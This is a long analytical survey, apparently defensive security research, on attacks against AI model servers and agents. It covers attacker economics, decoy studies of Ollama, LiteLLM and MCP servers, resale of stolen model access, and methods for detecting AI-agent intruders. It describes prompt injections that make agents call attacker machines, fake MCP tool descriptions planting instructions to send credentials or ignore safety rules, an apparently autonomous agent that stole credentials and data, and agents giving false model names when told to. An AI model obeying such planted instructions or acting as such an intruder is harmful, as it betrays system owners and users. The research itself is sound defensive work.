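These victims were ordinary websites, but an AI agent runs on the same sort of server. Each attempt cost about $4 and one in 12 succeeded, so a break-in had to be worth only about $50 to the hacker to cover the model bill. That estimate leaves out the hacker's time and the cost of turning access into money. Nobody has established what the break-ins earned, and Reuters could not find out how much data the hacker took. Such attacks can make money, though, since Reuters also mentions a separate spree, documented by the security company Gambit, in which an AI-driven attacker breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

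*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes a typical task this actor gave the agents. It listed the sites as confirmed shops in four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and said a program had already checked that customers could place orders. The hacker was therefore filtering out false positives before paying for an attack, much as an attacker would in Herley's model. The aim was apparently to gain lasting access to shops' payment systems and profit from it later. Fagerland found more than 20 open panels that looked malicious, and all of their operators seemed to be after money. However, he could see only attackers who forgot to lock their panels, and he assumes that states are more careful.

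AI also helps attackers choose targets. Suppose one target in 10,000 is viable and a success gains ten times what a failure costs. By Herley's figures, an attacker who can pick out the viable target from a pair of one viable and one non-viable target 90% of the time should attack only 0.19% of the viable targets. With 99% accuracy the share is 32%, or about 170 times as many victims. Herley doubted that attackers could become so accurate when victims are rare, because they would need many past victims to learn from. An AI agent that reads a company's website and judges what the company sells, what software it uses and whether it takes payments may get some of that accuracy without any past victims.

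Cheaper attempts also make an attacker less likely to run out of money before succeeding. In another of Herley's examples, attempts cost $20, one in 1,000 succeeds, and the attacker has $10,000. The attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At $2 an attempt, the same budget covers 5,000 attempts, and that chance falls below 1%.

Suppose AI cuts every cost in the table by 90% and changes nothing else. Stealing model access then makes $4,800. The planted instruction goes from a loss of $2,500 to a profit of $200, and the tailored attack goes from a loss of $6,000 to a profit of $8,400. A company now has to be worth only $16,000 to the attacker to justify a tailored attack, down from $160,000, and many more companies meet the lower threshold. *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026) attributes this argument to NorForge,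 which apparently thinks smaller online shops have become financially viable targets for the first time. The campaign is only partial evidence for that. Two smaller businesses confirmed to Reuters that the hacker had compromised them, but the traffic filter would have excluded very small shops.

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026), an April post on the company's scan of the web, applies the same reasoning to planted instructions. The scan found mostly crude attempts, and Google writes that "threat actors tend to engage based on cost/benefit considerations". Planting instructions used to be difficult, and an AI system that followed them often could not carry out the harmful action reliably. Google thinks both are changing. More capable agents are worth more to an attacker, and attackers have begun to automate their work with agents of their own. In the table's terms, Google thinks F and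 c are falling while p and g are rising. It expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated.

AI may not bring a flood of attacks, partly because AI attackers still fail a lot. *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a summary by the software distributor Softprom, reports that the security group Unit 42 reconstructed a May 2026 session in which an AI agent went after about 460 targets by itself. It mostly failed, with confirmed successes on 14 machines, or 3%. AI may also do little to lower some costs, such as that of turning stolen card numbers into goods or cash without getting caught. Defenders can use AI too. If better filters halved the success rate of the planted instruction in the table, its new profit of $200 would become a loss of $50.

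Even so, past attack rates may well understate future ones, and the number of attacks could grow much faster than the losses. Florêncio and Herley's point about attackers who share the same victims explains why. In the table, open servers yield $5,000 in total, and a thief spends $2,000 to get it. If several thieves find the same servers and split the takings equally, at most two can make a profit. When the cost falls to $200, up to 24 can. The owner of an open server would then see 12 times as many thieves, although the total value stolen would be the same.

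## Decoy AI servers and the traffic they draw

The most direct counts of attacks on AI servers come from decoys, whose only visitors are people and programs searching the internet for machines to use, attack or list. Most of the decoys described below imitate the model server Ollama, and some imitate the model gateway LiteLLM.

### How a decoy works

Security researchers grade decoys by how much a visitor can do with them. A low-interaction decoy gives fixed replies in the right format. A medium-interaction decoy partly works, for instance by keeping a record of what each visitor has done. A high-interaction decoy is a complete system that an intruder can take over. It reveals the most about what intruders want, but it costs more to run, and its owner has to prevent intruders from using it to attack others.

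Elzer and colleagues built the two simpler kinds of decoy, neither of which uses a language model. The low-interaction version lists a few popular models and answers every prompt with the same text. If a visitor deletes a model, the decoy sends a standard reply but keeps listing it. The medium-interaction version keeps a separate list for each visitor, so a deleted model disappears from that visitor's list. It can also do simple sums and repeat a word on request, because visitors often ask for that.

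A fake server with no model to run would answer suspiciously fast, so Elzer and colleagues timed a real Ollama server and built similar delays into the decoys. An ordinary prompt takes about three seconds, and asking for a model that is not in memory adds almost a minute. A simulated download of a model with eight billion parameters takes eight and a half minutes.

### What visitors ask for

The four decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in the cloud company DigitalOcean's Frankfurt data centre and two were on the researchers' university network. Each location had one decoy of each kind. Together they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 source addresses. About 79% of the requests were only queries about the server's available models or software version. Another 19% contained text for a model to process, and 1.4% were attempts to download, create or otherwise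 change models.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a similar pattern at 14 decoys that the company Vectoral put online in late October. The decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and the model server vLLM, and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests were for model lists, version checks and health checks. Another 7.5% were attempts to find passwords and configuration files, and 6.4% were attempts to exploit software that the decoys were not running, such as WordPress.

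Thieves check what servers are running before choosing a target, but search engines for servers do the same all day, and so do academics. For a year ending in February 2026, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, checked every ordinary (IPv4) internet address daily for an Ollama server and requested the models and version of each server they found. A decoy on Ollama's usual port during that year would have logged their requests alongside those from thieves.

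It is unclear how much of the inventory traffic is harmless, but an older figure suggests the share could be very large. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that MadPot, the decoy network of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recorded more than 100 million interactions a day, of which AWS could classify about 500,000, or 0.5%, as malicious. Those figures cover all kinds of software and predate most of the interest in AI servers.

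Browser labels are not much help in sorting visitors. The key thief hrbrmstr tracked forged the labels of the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies use to read the web, so anyone who filtered out those names as harmless would have discarded the thief's requests too. hrbrmstr considers ordinary background traffic "increasingly of little value" and now plants fake cloud keys on the decoys. The keys raise an alarm when somebody tries to use them, which a crawler that only lists servers has no reason to do.

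The two studies differ on how many visitors do more than take inventory. At least 36% of the addresses that reached Elzer and colleagues' decoys sent a prompt, compared with about 6% of those that reached Lenhard's. Many of Lenhard's visitors were looking for something else, such as passwords, WordPress or tool servers, but excluding them all would raise the share to only about 10%. Elzer and colleagues' decoys were also online three times as long, which gave visitors more time to come back with a prompt. Neither share is a safe estimate for another server.

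### Prompts that test the server

Most of the prompts were tests. More than half of the prompts that Elzer and colleagues collected were arithmetic, and others asked the model to repeat a word or reverse a string of letters. Such questions show whether the server works and roughly how capable its model is. One client sent Lenhard's decoys the same multiplication 6,408 times. It required the answer to include the word "router", so it may have been software checking that a server in a pool was still available.

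These tests can also expose a decoy. The most common family of prompts in Lenhard's data was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away, with different numbers each time so that a stored answer would be wrong. Elzer and colleagues received more than 1,500 requests to reverse a string, and even their medium-interaction decoy had no rule for answering them. An attacker who checks the answers will probably leave, so simple decoys probably undercount careful attackers.

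Decoys can also overcount careless attackers. Elzer and colleagues' low-interaction decoys, the less convincing kind, received 203,303 requests, compared with 87,584 for their medium-interaction decoys, although about the same number of addresses visited each kind. The researchers associate the difference with software that kept retrying or probing.

Very few visitors tried to make a model misbehave. Elzer and colleagues found 19 toxic prompts, such as requests for a methamphetamine recipe, among nearly 56,000. In Lenhard's data, about 7,700 requests (1.8%) were jailbreaks or attempts to extract hidden instructions, but they came from only 32 addresses.

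The gap between 19 and 7,700 is partly due to different definitions. Elzer and colleagues put 4,148 prompts, or 1.4% of all their requests, in a separate category for questions about the model or the system it runs on, including its hidden instructions. Many were only questions about which model was running, which Lenhard would treat as tests.

Visitors to an open server also have less need to jailbreak a model. Ollama lets anyone who can reach the server download a different one, and Elzer and colleagues recorded 501 attempts to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests. A customer talking to a shop's agent can't switch models. The low number of toxic prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often people try to jailbreak an agent that serves customers.

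### A few heavy senders

The typical address sent two or three requests to Elzer and colleagues' decoys, but one sent 63,690 to a low-interaction decoy, 22% of all traffic in the study. Without that address, the average falls from 866 to 676 requests per decoy-day.

GreyNoise's count is even more lopsided. Two addresses produced 80,469 of its 91,403 sessions in eleven days, starting on 28 December 2025, while trying more than 70 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They averaged about 7,300 sessions a day, while the rest of the period, from October to January, averaged roughly 100 a day. A study that missed those eleven days would have reported far less traffic.

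Most of the remaining sessions may not have been criminal either, since security researchers probably ran the other campaign GreyNoise reported. A single software fingerprint appeared in 99% of that campaign's attacks, and the campaign produced 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas.

Another decoy system, Yáñez and Tobón's HIVE-AI, imitated five AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, at a single site. According to a summary by Elzer and colleagues, it received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Yáñez and Tobón focused more on using language models to analyse the captured traffic than on counting it. Those models need protection too, because the traffic can contain prompt injections.

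AWS has by far the largest decoy network. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports the network's figures for AI software. These figures include only attempts to exploit known flaws, so they leave out the inventory requests that dominate the other studies.

| Source | Decoys | Days | What it counted | Source addresses | Requests per decoy-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
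| Elzer and colleagues | 4 | 84 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | 866 |
| Lenhard | 14 | 28 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 | 1,089 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 site, 5 services | 20 | 16,682 requests | 1,229 | 834 per site |
| GreyNoise | Not stated | October to January | 91,403 sessions | Not stated | Unknown |
| Sugue, on AWS | Tens of thousands, of all kinds | 92 | 6.2 million exploit attempts | Not stated | Unknown |

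The three rates that can be calculated are surprisingly close, partly by luck. HIVE-AI's figure falls to 167 requests a day if each of its five services counts as a separate decoy. Elzer and colleagues' four decoys each received between 244 and 1,859 requests a day. A reasonable guess is that an open model server receives a few hundred to a couple of thousand requests a day, most of them inventory requests.

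Location explains some of the range. The medium-interaction decoy in the cloud received 3.3 times as many requests as the identical one at the university. Neither had a known owner or anything worth stealing, so the importance of the target cannot explain the gap. People looking for model servers have good reason to search cloud addresses first, so the gap fits the prediction from routine activity theory that visibility matters more than importance on the server route. However, each location had only one decoy of each kind, so a few heavy senders could have produced much of the difference.

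About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either few actors scan widely, or those who do spread the work over many addresses. In either case, a fifth decoy would probably have recorded many new addresses, so the total of 2,793 depends on how many decoys the researchers ran.

### How fast attacks are growing

AWS counted about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Sugue. Attempts on all the other technologies that MadPot tracks grew by about 80%. Antipov (2026) gives the same figures in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, a Russian trade-press article, and dates their publication to 3 December.

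Some of the rise may come from AWS adding decoys. If AWS had tripled its AI decoys and attackers had tripled their attempts on each one, the total would have risen ninefold, which is about what happened. Neither Sugue nor Antipov gives the number of AI decoys in either quarter.

If the entire 80% came from a larger network, and AWS added AI decoys at the same pace as other kinds, attempts per AI decoy would still have risen about fivefold. But a company that wants to study attacks on AI has good reason to add AI decoys faster than other kinds, and in that case the rise per decoy would be smaller.

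Daily interactions with AWS's MadPot network rose from more than 100 million in 2023 to more than 750 million by the time of a later AWS post, and are now nearly 2 billion. AWS wrote in an earlier post that it had added hundreds of new detections and imitated services, so some of the increase may come from changes to MadPot itself. The figures therefore don't show that the internet has 20 times as many attackers as in 2023.

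New flaws also raise the count. Sugue reports that more than 70% of the AI-targeted exploits seen in 2026 were new to MadPot, and nearly half were for flaws disclosed that year. An attempt can be counted as an attack on a known flaw only once the flaw is known, so a year with many disclosures will produce more recorded attempts even if attackers are no busier. Attackers who target AI seem to pick up new exploits faster than the mass attackers in Symantec's records, who typically used an exploit for two years before replacing it.

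The time before a new decoy is first attacked is a better guide to growth, because adding decoys elsewhere does not shorten the wait at any one of them. According to Sugue, the median time for an AI-targeted exploit to reach a new AI decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. If exploits arrive at random at a steady average rate λ, the chance of at least one within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the median wait T is

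T = ln 2 / λ

A median of 19.5 hours then corresponds to about 0.9 exploits a day, and 107 minutes to about 9. These rates are rough because real attacks come in bursts. Better detection could explain part of the change, because an exploit that AWS failed to recognise in 2024 would not have ended the measured wait. But detection alone seems unlikely to have made the wait 11 times shorter.

Attacks on AI software still arrive more slowly than attacks on software in general. AWS wrote in an older post that scanners find a new decoy of any kind within about 90 seconds and that someone tries to break in after three minutes on average. In the new figures, the fastest result was something reaching an AI decoy 87 seconds after it went online, which is not unusual by that standard. Antipov presents this as a record for exploitation, but Sugue describes it as first contact, which could have been a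 harmless scan. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours.

Attacks on AI software are also a small part of what MadPot records. The third-quarter figure averages about 67,000 attempts a day, compared with nearly 2 billion interactions of all kinds. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because most interactions are not exploit attempts, but anyone who secures only the AI part of a server ignores most of the traffic that reaches it.

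Most of these counts come from companies that benefit when readers worry about attacks. Vectoral sells fraud detection, GreyNoise sells information about attackers, and AWS sells cloud services that include security. GreyNoise tells operators of exposed servers that they are "likely already on someone's list". The numbers may be accurate, but a company has little reason to write about a quarter when its decoys drew little traffic, so published counts probably overrepresent busy periods. Lenhard is more restrained, heading one section "Jailbreaks Were Rare" and calling the overall findings "nothing groundbreaking". Elzer and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can redo their count.

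### How many real servers are exposed

On an average day in the year to February 2026, Xu and colleagues found 13,254 Ollama servers that answered requests from strangers. The daily count rose from 10,473 at the start of that period to a peak of 16,821 in April 2025, and was 16,059 at the end. Elzer and colleagues cite a Shodan count of nearly 20,000 in 2026. Xu and colleagues also mention a much higher industry estimate of more than 175,000, and their own scans found 152,137 different addresses over the whole year.

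The counts differ so much because most servers do not stay exposed for long. About 26% of the addresses answered on only one day, and half answered on five days or fewer. On an average day, about 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, so the total hardly changed even though about 6% of the servers were replaced. However, 10% of addresses answered on at least 90 days, which pulls the average up to about 32 days.

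The daily figure is more relevant to someone looking for a free model today. The yearly figure is closer to the number of servers that were exposed at some point, though it counts a server twice if its address changed. Both figures include some decoys, because Xu and colleagues counted any address that gave the expected Ollama response, which a good decoy is designed to give.

In 2024, the median wait before the first exploit arrived was 19.5 hours, so a server online for only a day had a fair chance of being gone by then. The median has since fallen to 107 minutes, which leaves such a server very little chance, assuming that attackers find real servers as quickly as they find AWS's decoys. Most real servers are online for far less than the 84 days that Elzer and colleagues' decoys were, so a typical owner would receive fewer requests in total than one of those decoys did, even at the same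 daily rate.

Servers that stay up longer are rarely patched. For five known flaws, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4% to 2.9% of the servers running an older version had updated by the end of the study. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and preceded the fix for a flaw that lets an intruder run commands on the machine. The share of servers without that fix rose slightly, from 7.9% to 9.3%. Someone with an old exploit for Ollama therefore has little reason to develop a new one, which fits the model of the work-averse attacker.

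Many of the servers would be of limited use to a thief who wants to resell access. By January 2026, about 6,400 of them listed a 271-megabyte model that is far less capable than the paid models people want at a discount. Servers listed nearly four models on average, so some of these also had better ones. These differences in value may be one reason why so many visitors ask which models a server has and then leave.

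These figures cover only Ollama, not model gateways or MCP servers. Xu and colleagues warn against applying the figures to other model servers, such as vLLM, which people install and protect differently.

### Decoys without an agent

All these decoys imitate servers or model services, whereas a customer-service agent is a finished product with a brand, instructions, tools and users. Elzer and colleagues saw no planted instructions, but their decoys read no web pages or email, so nobody could have attacked them that way. The decoys also had no working model, so a visitor who wanted to use one to attack somebody else would have had to give up after a few useless answers.

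Some visitors showed an interest in agents. A few visitors to Elzer and colleagues' decoys tried to get the model to use tools, for example to read and write files. In Lenhard's data, 2,161 addresses (19% of the total) looked for MCP servers or other tool servers, more than three times as many as used a model without permission. Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests, but the table in the same post lists it under addresses, and the stated 1.4% of traffic would be about 6,000 requests. Many of these visitors may have been scanners checking for MCP servers along with everything else.

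Lenhard was more worried by requests that tried to replace a server's model with a different one. Whoever controlled the replacement could change the answers that other programs receive, including the instructions that tell an agent which tools to use. The attack would then affect every agent that depends on the server, and the agents' operators might find nothing odd in their own conversation logs.

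A decoy for attacks made through conversation would be much harder to build. Scanning software will find an unadvertised server, but hardly anyone will come across a fake hotel's chat window. If the decoy's owner advertised the hotel, genuine customers would ask about rooms. A visit would then no longer be suspicious in itself, and the owner would have to read the conversations to find the attacks, as a real hotel would.

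## What intruders did inside decoys and how many were AI agents

A request for a server's list of models could come from a thief, a student or a search engine. What visitors do inside a decoy shows more about their motives, but few go that far. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a summary in a threat feed, describes a decoy MCP server that researchers left open to anyone from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it and 596 used the MCP protocol, but only 24 (2.4% of all sources) went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times.

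Nineteen of the 24 intruders were looking for passwords or keys. Four tried to break out of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the decoy ran. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. With so few intruders, though, one or two busy programs could account for most of the rise.

### Miners and master keys

In August 2026, Wiz described 90 days of attacks on its decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building agents. It did not report how many sessions or attackers it saw, so its findings show which motives exist but not how common each one is.

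The most straightforward thing intruders did was mine cryptocurrency. A flaw in LiteLLM's feature for testing connections to MCP servers let intruders run their own program, which installed a miner and then sent back a normal reply so that the test appeared to succeed. On another decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder named after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An administrator would expect to see that folder on a machine used for AI work.

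Other intruders read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file on the disk contained it, which suggests that whoever wrote their tools knew LiteLLM well. In the same sessions, they asked which model was behind the gateway. Wiz thinks the answer helps an intruder decide whether to steal the key, use the model on the spot or move on. This may explain why so many visitors to simpler decoys ask the model what it is.

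Wiz also reports prompt injections against tools for building agents, including LangChain and Flowise. The intruders could not see what the agent did, so they apparently told it to run a command that would contact a machine they controlled. If the machine received the contact, they knew the agent had obeyed. In the successful sessions, they then fetched more commands and installed a miner.

Wiz recorded the commands that ran but not these prompts. It reconstructed a likely prompt from published examples of the technique. The reconstruction fits the record of which programs started which others, but the prompt injection is still an inference, because tools of this kind also have ordinary software flaws that let intruders run commands.

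Over Christmas, GreyNoise saw intruders, probably security researchers, who also made decoy servers contact an outside machine. That contact is enough for someone who only wants to prove that a flaw exists. The intruders Wiz saw went on to install a miner, and only that step showed the difference in motive.

### What thieves tried to buy with stolen keys

Thieves can use a stolen cloud key for AI models, storage, email or anything else the account allows, so their attempts to use one give a clue to their motives. hrbrmstr plants fake Amazon credentials on decoys to record these attempts, with a rule attached that makes almost every request fail.

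On 29 August 2026, one decoy gave 17 sets of credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, the machine began using them to call Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest generative model. All 19 calls failed. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took a credential and tried the same model, again within ten seconds. The decoys gave out 52 sets of credentials over six days, or 53 according to the post's summary.

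hrbrmstr offers three explanations. The thief may have been checking that the keys worked before selling them, may have wanted a large amount of cheap model use, or may have been exploring what else the keys could open. The choice of model fits a check before sale quite well, since a test call does not need a capable model, but it does not rule out the other two. It is also uncertain whether the six machines in this campaign belonged to one person or to several who shared a tool.

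A second operator, using different software, made 34 calls in one second with stolen credentials to check how many emails and text messages the account could send. This looks like preparation for spam or phishing and has nothing to do with AI. The two operators' motives would have been hard to tell apart before they used what they had stolen.

Such speed seems normal. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes five days in May when six separate set-ups stole Amazon keys from decoy AI infrastructure. Most of the keys were checked for validity on Amazon's systems in under 90 seconds. On the MCP decoy that OffSeq summarises, intruders later used three stolen credentials, two of them to try to run AI models. This is direct evidence of model-access theft, but it comes from only two credentials in nearly three months.

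### The market for stolen model access

Thieves can sell any stolen model access they don't use. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, written for the security company Pillar, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced how one business found and sold such access. The business found open model servers through Shodan, Censys or its own scanners. Typically two to eight hours after a scan, a machine tied to the business visited those servers, tried common placeholder keys, listed the models and checked the quality of their answers.

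The business then sold discounted access through a site called silver.inc, a single gateway to models from more than 30 providers. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. To customers, the site would have looked much like a legitimate gateway.

Cohen and Fogel attribute the business to someone who uses the name "Hecker", partly because that name appears on the site's administration page. They also found that the business shared infrastructure with another service. They describe the attribution as complete, but they have only an alias and no legal identity. They give no figures for customers or income, so it is unclear how much of the theft seen on decoys supplies this market.

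The reseller made only some of the 972 attacks a day that Techzine reported. Pillar's decoy recorded 35,000 sessions of all kinds in 40 days, which averages 875 a day rather than 972. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a campaign against MCP servers that Cohen and Fogel could not connect to silver.inc, so the reseller accounted for at most 40% at that point.

An ordinary user of borrowed access also seems to have connected to a decoy. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which summarises an August 2026 diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a decoy that somebody added to a service offering "free" models. A real coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, directory details and a list of the tools on its user's machine. The decoy did not try to use those tools, but a criminal running the server could have read everything and sent back instructions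 for the agent to carry out.

The person using that coding agent may not have known that the model was not really free. Such a person looks the same as a thief in a decoy's logs, so some of the "attackers" who send ordinary work to open servers may be a thief's customers.

### Using a victim's model against somebody else

Some intruders want a model to use in their next attack. Zenity Labs put decoy agents, gateways, MCP servers and model servers in several clouds and regions. Attackers arrived almost immediately, and some were exploiting newly published flaws within a day. Visitors tried to run ready-made hacking agents on the decoys' models, and one of those agents targeted a live website. Zenity has not published counts of any of this. It uses the results to build its product, according to its *Proof Over Prediction*.

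Sekoia, another security company, described a similar case in October 2026. Its decoy ran Flowise, which people use to build agents and connect them to databases and other tools. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials, then tried to use its agent as a hacking assistant by giving it real-world reconnaissance to analyse. This is one of the few decoy cases in which a stranger misused an agent by talking to it, although the attacker wanted help against others rather than a refund or a customer's record.

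AWS saw a larger operation of this kind. Sugue reports that someone used an exposed model server to run a team of AI agents, whose tasks included guessing passwords, searching for open ports and thinking up cryptocurrency frauds. The operator gave the agents a chat channel to share scan results and ask each other what to do next. One actor was probably behind all the agents, however many took part.

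Another visitor tried to add fake tools to one of AWS's decoy MCP servers. Agents read a tool's description to learn what it does, and the visitor had planted instructions in these descriptions to send credentials to an outside machine, write ransomware or ignore safety rules. AWS thinks the visitor was only testing the method. The server never registered the fake tools, AWS saw no agent read them, and the visitor deleted the files afterwards. The visitor could have been a researcher or a criminal practising for later.

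### Which motives have good evidence

Most of the evidence of extortion here is second-hand. Wiz mentions that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks through flaws in LiteLLM. In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion operation that an AI agent carried out after entering through Langflow, another tool for building agents. Neither case shows how often extortionists look for AI servers.

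| Motive | What intruders did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptomining | Installed miners on several kinds of decoy | Strong, because a miner has only one use |
| Free or resold model access | Tried stolen keys on AI models, checked open servers, sold access | Strong, with several separate studies, but the share meant for resale is unknown |
| Help with attacks on others | Ran hacking agents on decoys' models, asked an agent to analyse targets | Good, but only a few cases |
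| Security research | Made servers contact an outside machine | Moderate, since it depends on GreyNoise's reading of the tools used |
| Extortion | Entered through tools for building agents | Moderate for individual cases, weak for frequency |
| Spam or phishing | Checked how many messages an account could send | Weak, because it rests on one operator and an inferred purpose |
| Planting instructions in tools | Tested the method and deleted the files | Weak, because there was one visitor and no victim |

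Pranksters, competitors, marketers, refund fraudsters and site owners defending their content hardly appear among the intruders. Their near-absence is weak evidence that they leave real agents alone, because the decoys had no brand or customers to attract them. State hackers do not appear either, but one who took a key and left would look much like any other thief, and one who wanted a particular ministry's files would have no reason to visit a decoy.

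The well-supported motives are also those for which an anonymous server is good enough, as the economics of attacking a crowd would suggest.

### Prompts that only an AI agent should follow

A script, a person and an AI agent can all send the same commands to a server. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to tell them apart for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They built fake servers that accepted remote logins and put them at ten internet addresses in various countries. They gave some servers names that suggested government or defence work and made sure Shodan and Censys listed them all.

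Reworr and Volkov placed prompt injections aimed at the attackers on the servers, in the greeting after login, in the output of common commands and in files. One described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script would ignore this because nobody had programmed it to answer. If a visitor followed the first instruction, the decoy presented a second one with a question about the visitor's original purpose.

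People can follow such instructions too, so the second test was speed. Reworr and Volkov's test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. Speed alone could not identify an AI agent, because most ordinary attack scripts are just as fast. A visitor had to follow the embedded prompt to count as a potential agent, and also reply quickly to count as a confirmed one.

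In about three months, up to January 2025, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible agents, or about one per million attempts. That count may be too high, because one visitor followed the prompt but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person playing along. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the same project with a slightly lower total of attempts, reports seven potential agents and only one confirmed.

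By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, with 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed. The 14 detections probably represent fewer separate actors, because they came from seven source addresses, and two nearly identical addresses produced six of them.

If both totals belong to one running count, the decoy recorded another 8.5 million attempts after the paper but only six more possible agents. The share of detected agents therefore did not rise during 2025. Perhaps AI agents were rarely used to guess passwords on ordinary servers, since simple scripts already do that well. Agents may also have connected without responding to the bait. The dashboard data can't distinguish between these explanations.

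### An intruder that took 94 actions

The evidence in the most detailed case from late 2026 is behavioural only. AWS set up a decoy MCP server with invented tools, including some that appeared to retrieve cloud credentials and run commands. According to Sugue, an intruder asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, chose one that supplied fake credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection to the machine.

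Over the next 12.7 minutes, the intruder took 94 actions, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. It mapped the account's storage and users, set up a way to keep its access, and requested a key for Amazon's AI models. It tried five ways of getting data out, switching methods when one failed. AWS judged with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, not a person or a fixed script, based on how quickly it understood unfamiliar tools and the timing between its actions.

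Some of these signs are stronger evidence of AI than others. The 348 milliseconds rule out a person reading the list for the first time, but a simple script could search the descriptions for the word "credentials" just as fast. Reworr and Volkov's test agents were several times slower, though newer models may not be. Testing a key within ten seconds doesn't require AI either, since the thief that hrbrmstr tracked did it with what seems to have been a single script. The changes of method are harder for a script to produce, unless its author had prepared all five methods. Moderate confidence that AI was involved seems about right.

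Sysdig had reported its first intrusion by an AI agent on 10 May 2026. After a break-in through a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, an agent took over and reached an internal database. The attack took under an hour, and copying the database took less than two minutes. At one point the intruder spread 12 requests over 11 source addresses in 22 seconds, so a defender who counted addresses would have seen 11 visitors. In the July extortion case, the intruder went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, and Sysdig treated this kind of recovery from errors as a sign of an agent.

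A person and an AI agent can also share the work of an attack. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes research by the security company Gambit on criminals who used a coding agent for the slower steps of their attacks. Gambit's findings suggest that experienced criminals who use agents this way are a nearer threat than agents that replace them. A decoy that logs only the person's or only the agent's steps would record the attacker as human or AI depending on whose steps it logged.

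### Identifying the model behind an attack

Another weakness of embedded prompts is that an agent may recognise them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore built decoys that require an agent to give identifying information to get what it is trying to obtain. The agent answers the decoy's questions as part of its own attack, so the approach doesn't depend on it obeying a stranger's instruction.

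One decoy is an MCP server that appears to hold keys and passwords for electricity substations. A visitor must state which model it is running before the server opens a session. The server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, which agents often give at first. It then requires short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it releases the fake keys.

If the visitor gives no believable name, the researchers examine its writing. They turn each text into a list of numbers that records how often it uses short sequences of letters, with more weight on the distinctive ones. The average over a visitor's texts is its fingerprint, f. Each known model m has a stored average, Tₘ, from earlier test attacks, and μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints. The method chooses the model for which

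cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

is largest. The cosine is higher when two fingerprints differ from the average in the same direction. Researchers can add a new model by storing a few of its texts, without retraining anything.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models. On the two decoys that collected writing, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks with the combined method. Most of that success came from the agents' own statements. With the writing alone, they identified the model in 36% to 54% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

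The researchers then told six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of attacks. Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% for a method that accepted any plausible name. A method that used the agents' writing still identified the right model 77% of the time, although it was tested on a single task and had already been given examples of the same models' work.

A separate decoy tried to identify the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands. Harnesses have different time limits, so the decoy held one request open for 150 seconds, for instance, and recorded when the visitor gave up. It also showed the visitor several fake passwords, because certain harnesses partly hide some of them from the model. The decoy picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of attacks.

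Every attacker in the tests was an AI agent, so these figures don't measure how reliably AI attackers can be detected or how often a script or a person would be mistaken for one. A correct answer identifies the model but not its user, and many unrelated people may attack with the same popular model. Knowing the model could still help link attacks to a campaign when combined with other evidence, such as shared tools or addresses.

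Pasquini and colleagues also compared their approach with an embedded prompt. They used the published "important message" injection, the kind Palisade's decoy was based on, to ask attacking agents for their model's name. In 30 attacks by five models on servers with that injection, no model gave its own name. When the server required the name for entry, the agents gave it in 14 of 15 attacks.

The agents sent something to the address specified in the injection 27 times, but only blank messages, placeholders or a false name. The researchers also read the agents' messages and reasoning. For this analysis, they excluded 20 of the 60 runs in the whole comparison because the agent had looked up a machine name that contained the word "trap". In all 21 remaining runs with an injection, the agent recognised it as an injection during the attack. In 12 of those runs, the agent went on to call the server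 a decoy or trap.

### Why the counts from 2025 and 2026 do not form a trend

Palisade's decoy recorded one possible AI agent per million attempts, and by late 2026 several companies had watched AI agents break in. Attacks by agents probably rose steeply in between, because agents became much better and cheaper, but these counts cannot measure the rise.

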